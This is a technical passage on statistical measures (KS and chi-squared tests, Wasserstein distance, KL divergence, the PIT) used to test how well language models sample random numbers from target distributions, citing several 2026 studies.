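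Most of this work doesn't use the PIT. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) covers 15 distributions and collects 1,000 values either in one long response or in 1,000 separate requests. It compares continuous values with 1,000 computer-generated ones in a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and discrete values with their theoretical probabilities in a chi-squared test. Since the target cdf is known, the computer-generated sample only adds noise, which raises the rejection threshold at the 5 per cent level from 0.043 to 0.061. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the empirical cdf of the values with the target cdf directly. It does not compute the PIT, but for a continuous target the gap between these two cdfs is the same as the gap between the empirical cdf of the PIT values and the diagonal.

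Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 families of distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. Their main measure, the Wasserstein distance, sorts the N values and compares each with the matching quantile of the target:

W = (1/N) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − F⁻((i − 0.5)/N)|.

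They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the correct ones. Fine-tuning reduced the Wasserstein error by a median factor of two to four, though it often made the models worse at arithmetic.

The Wasserstein distance is in the units of the outcome and has no upper limit. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for a count from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, one model once gave a number around 10³¹. That single answer raised the error for the prompt to 1.4 × 10²⁸ relative to the spread of the target. The randomised PIT of the same answer would be practically 1, and one value among 1,000 can move the cdf of the PIT values by at most 0.001. The PIT would therefore describe the other 999 answers better, but would barely reflect how extreme that one was.
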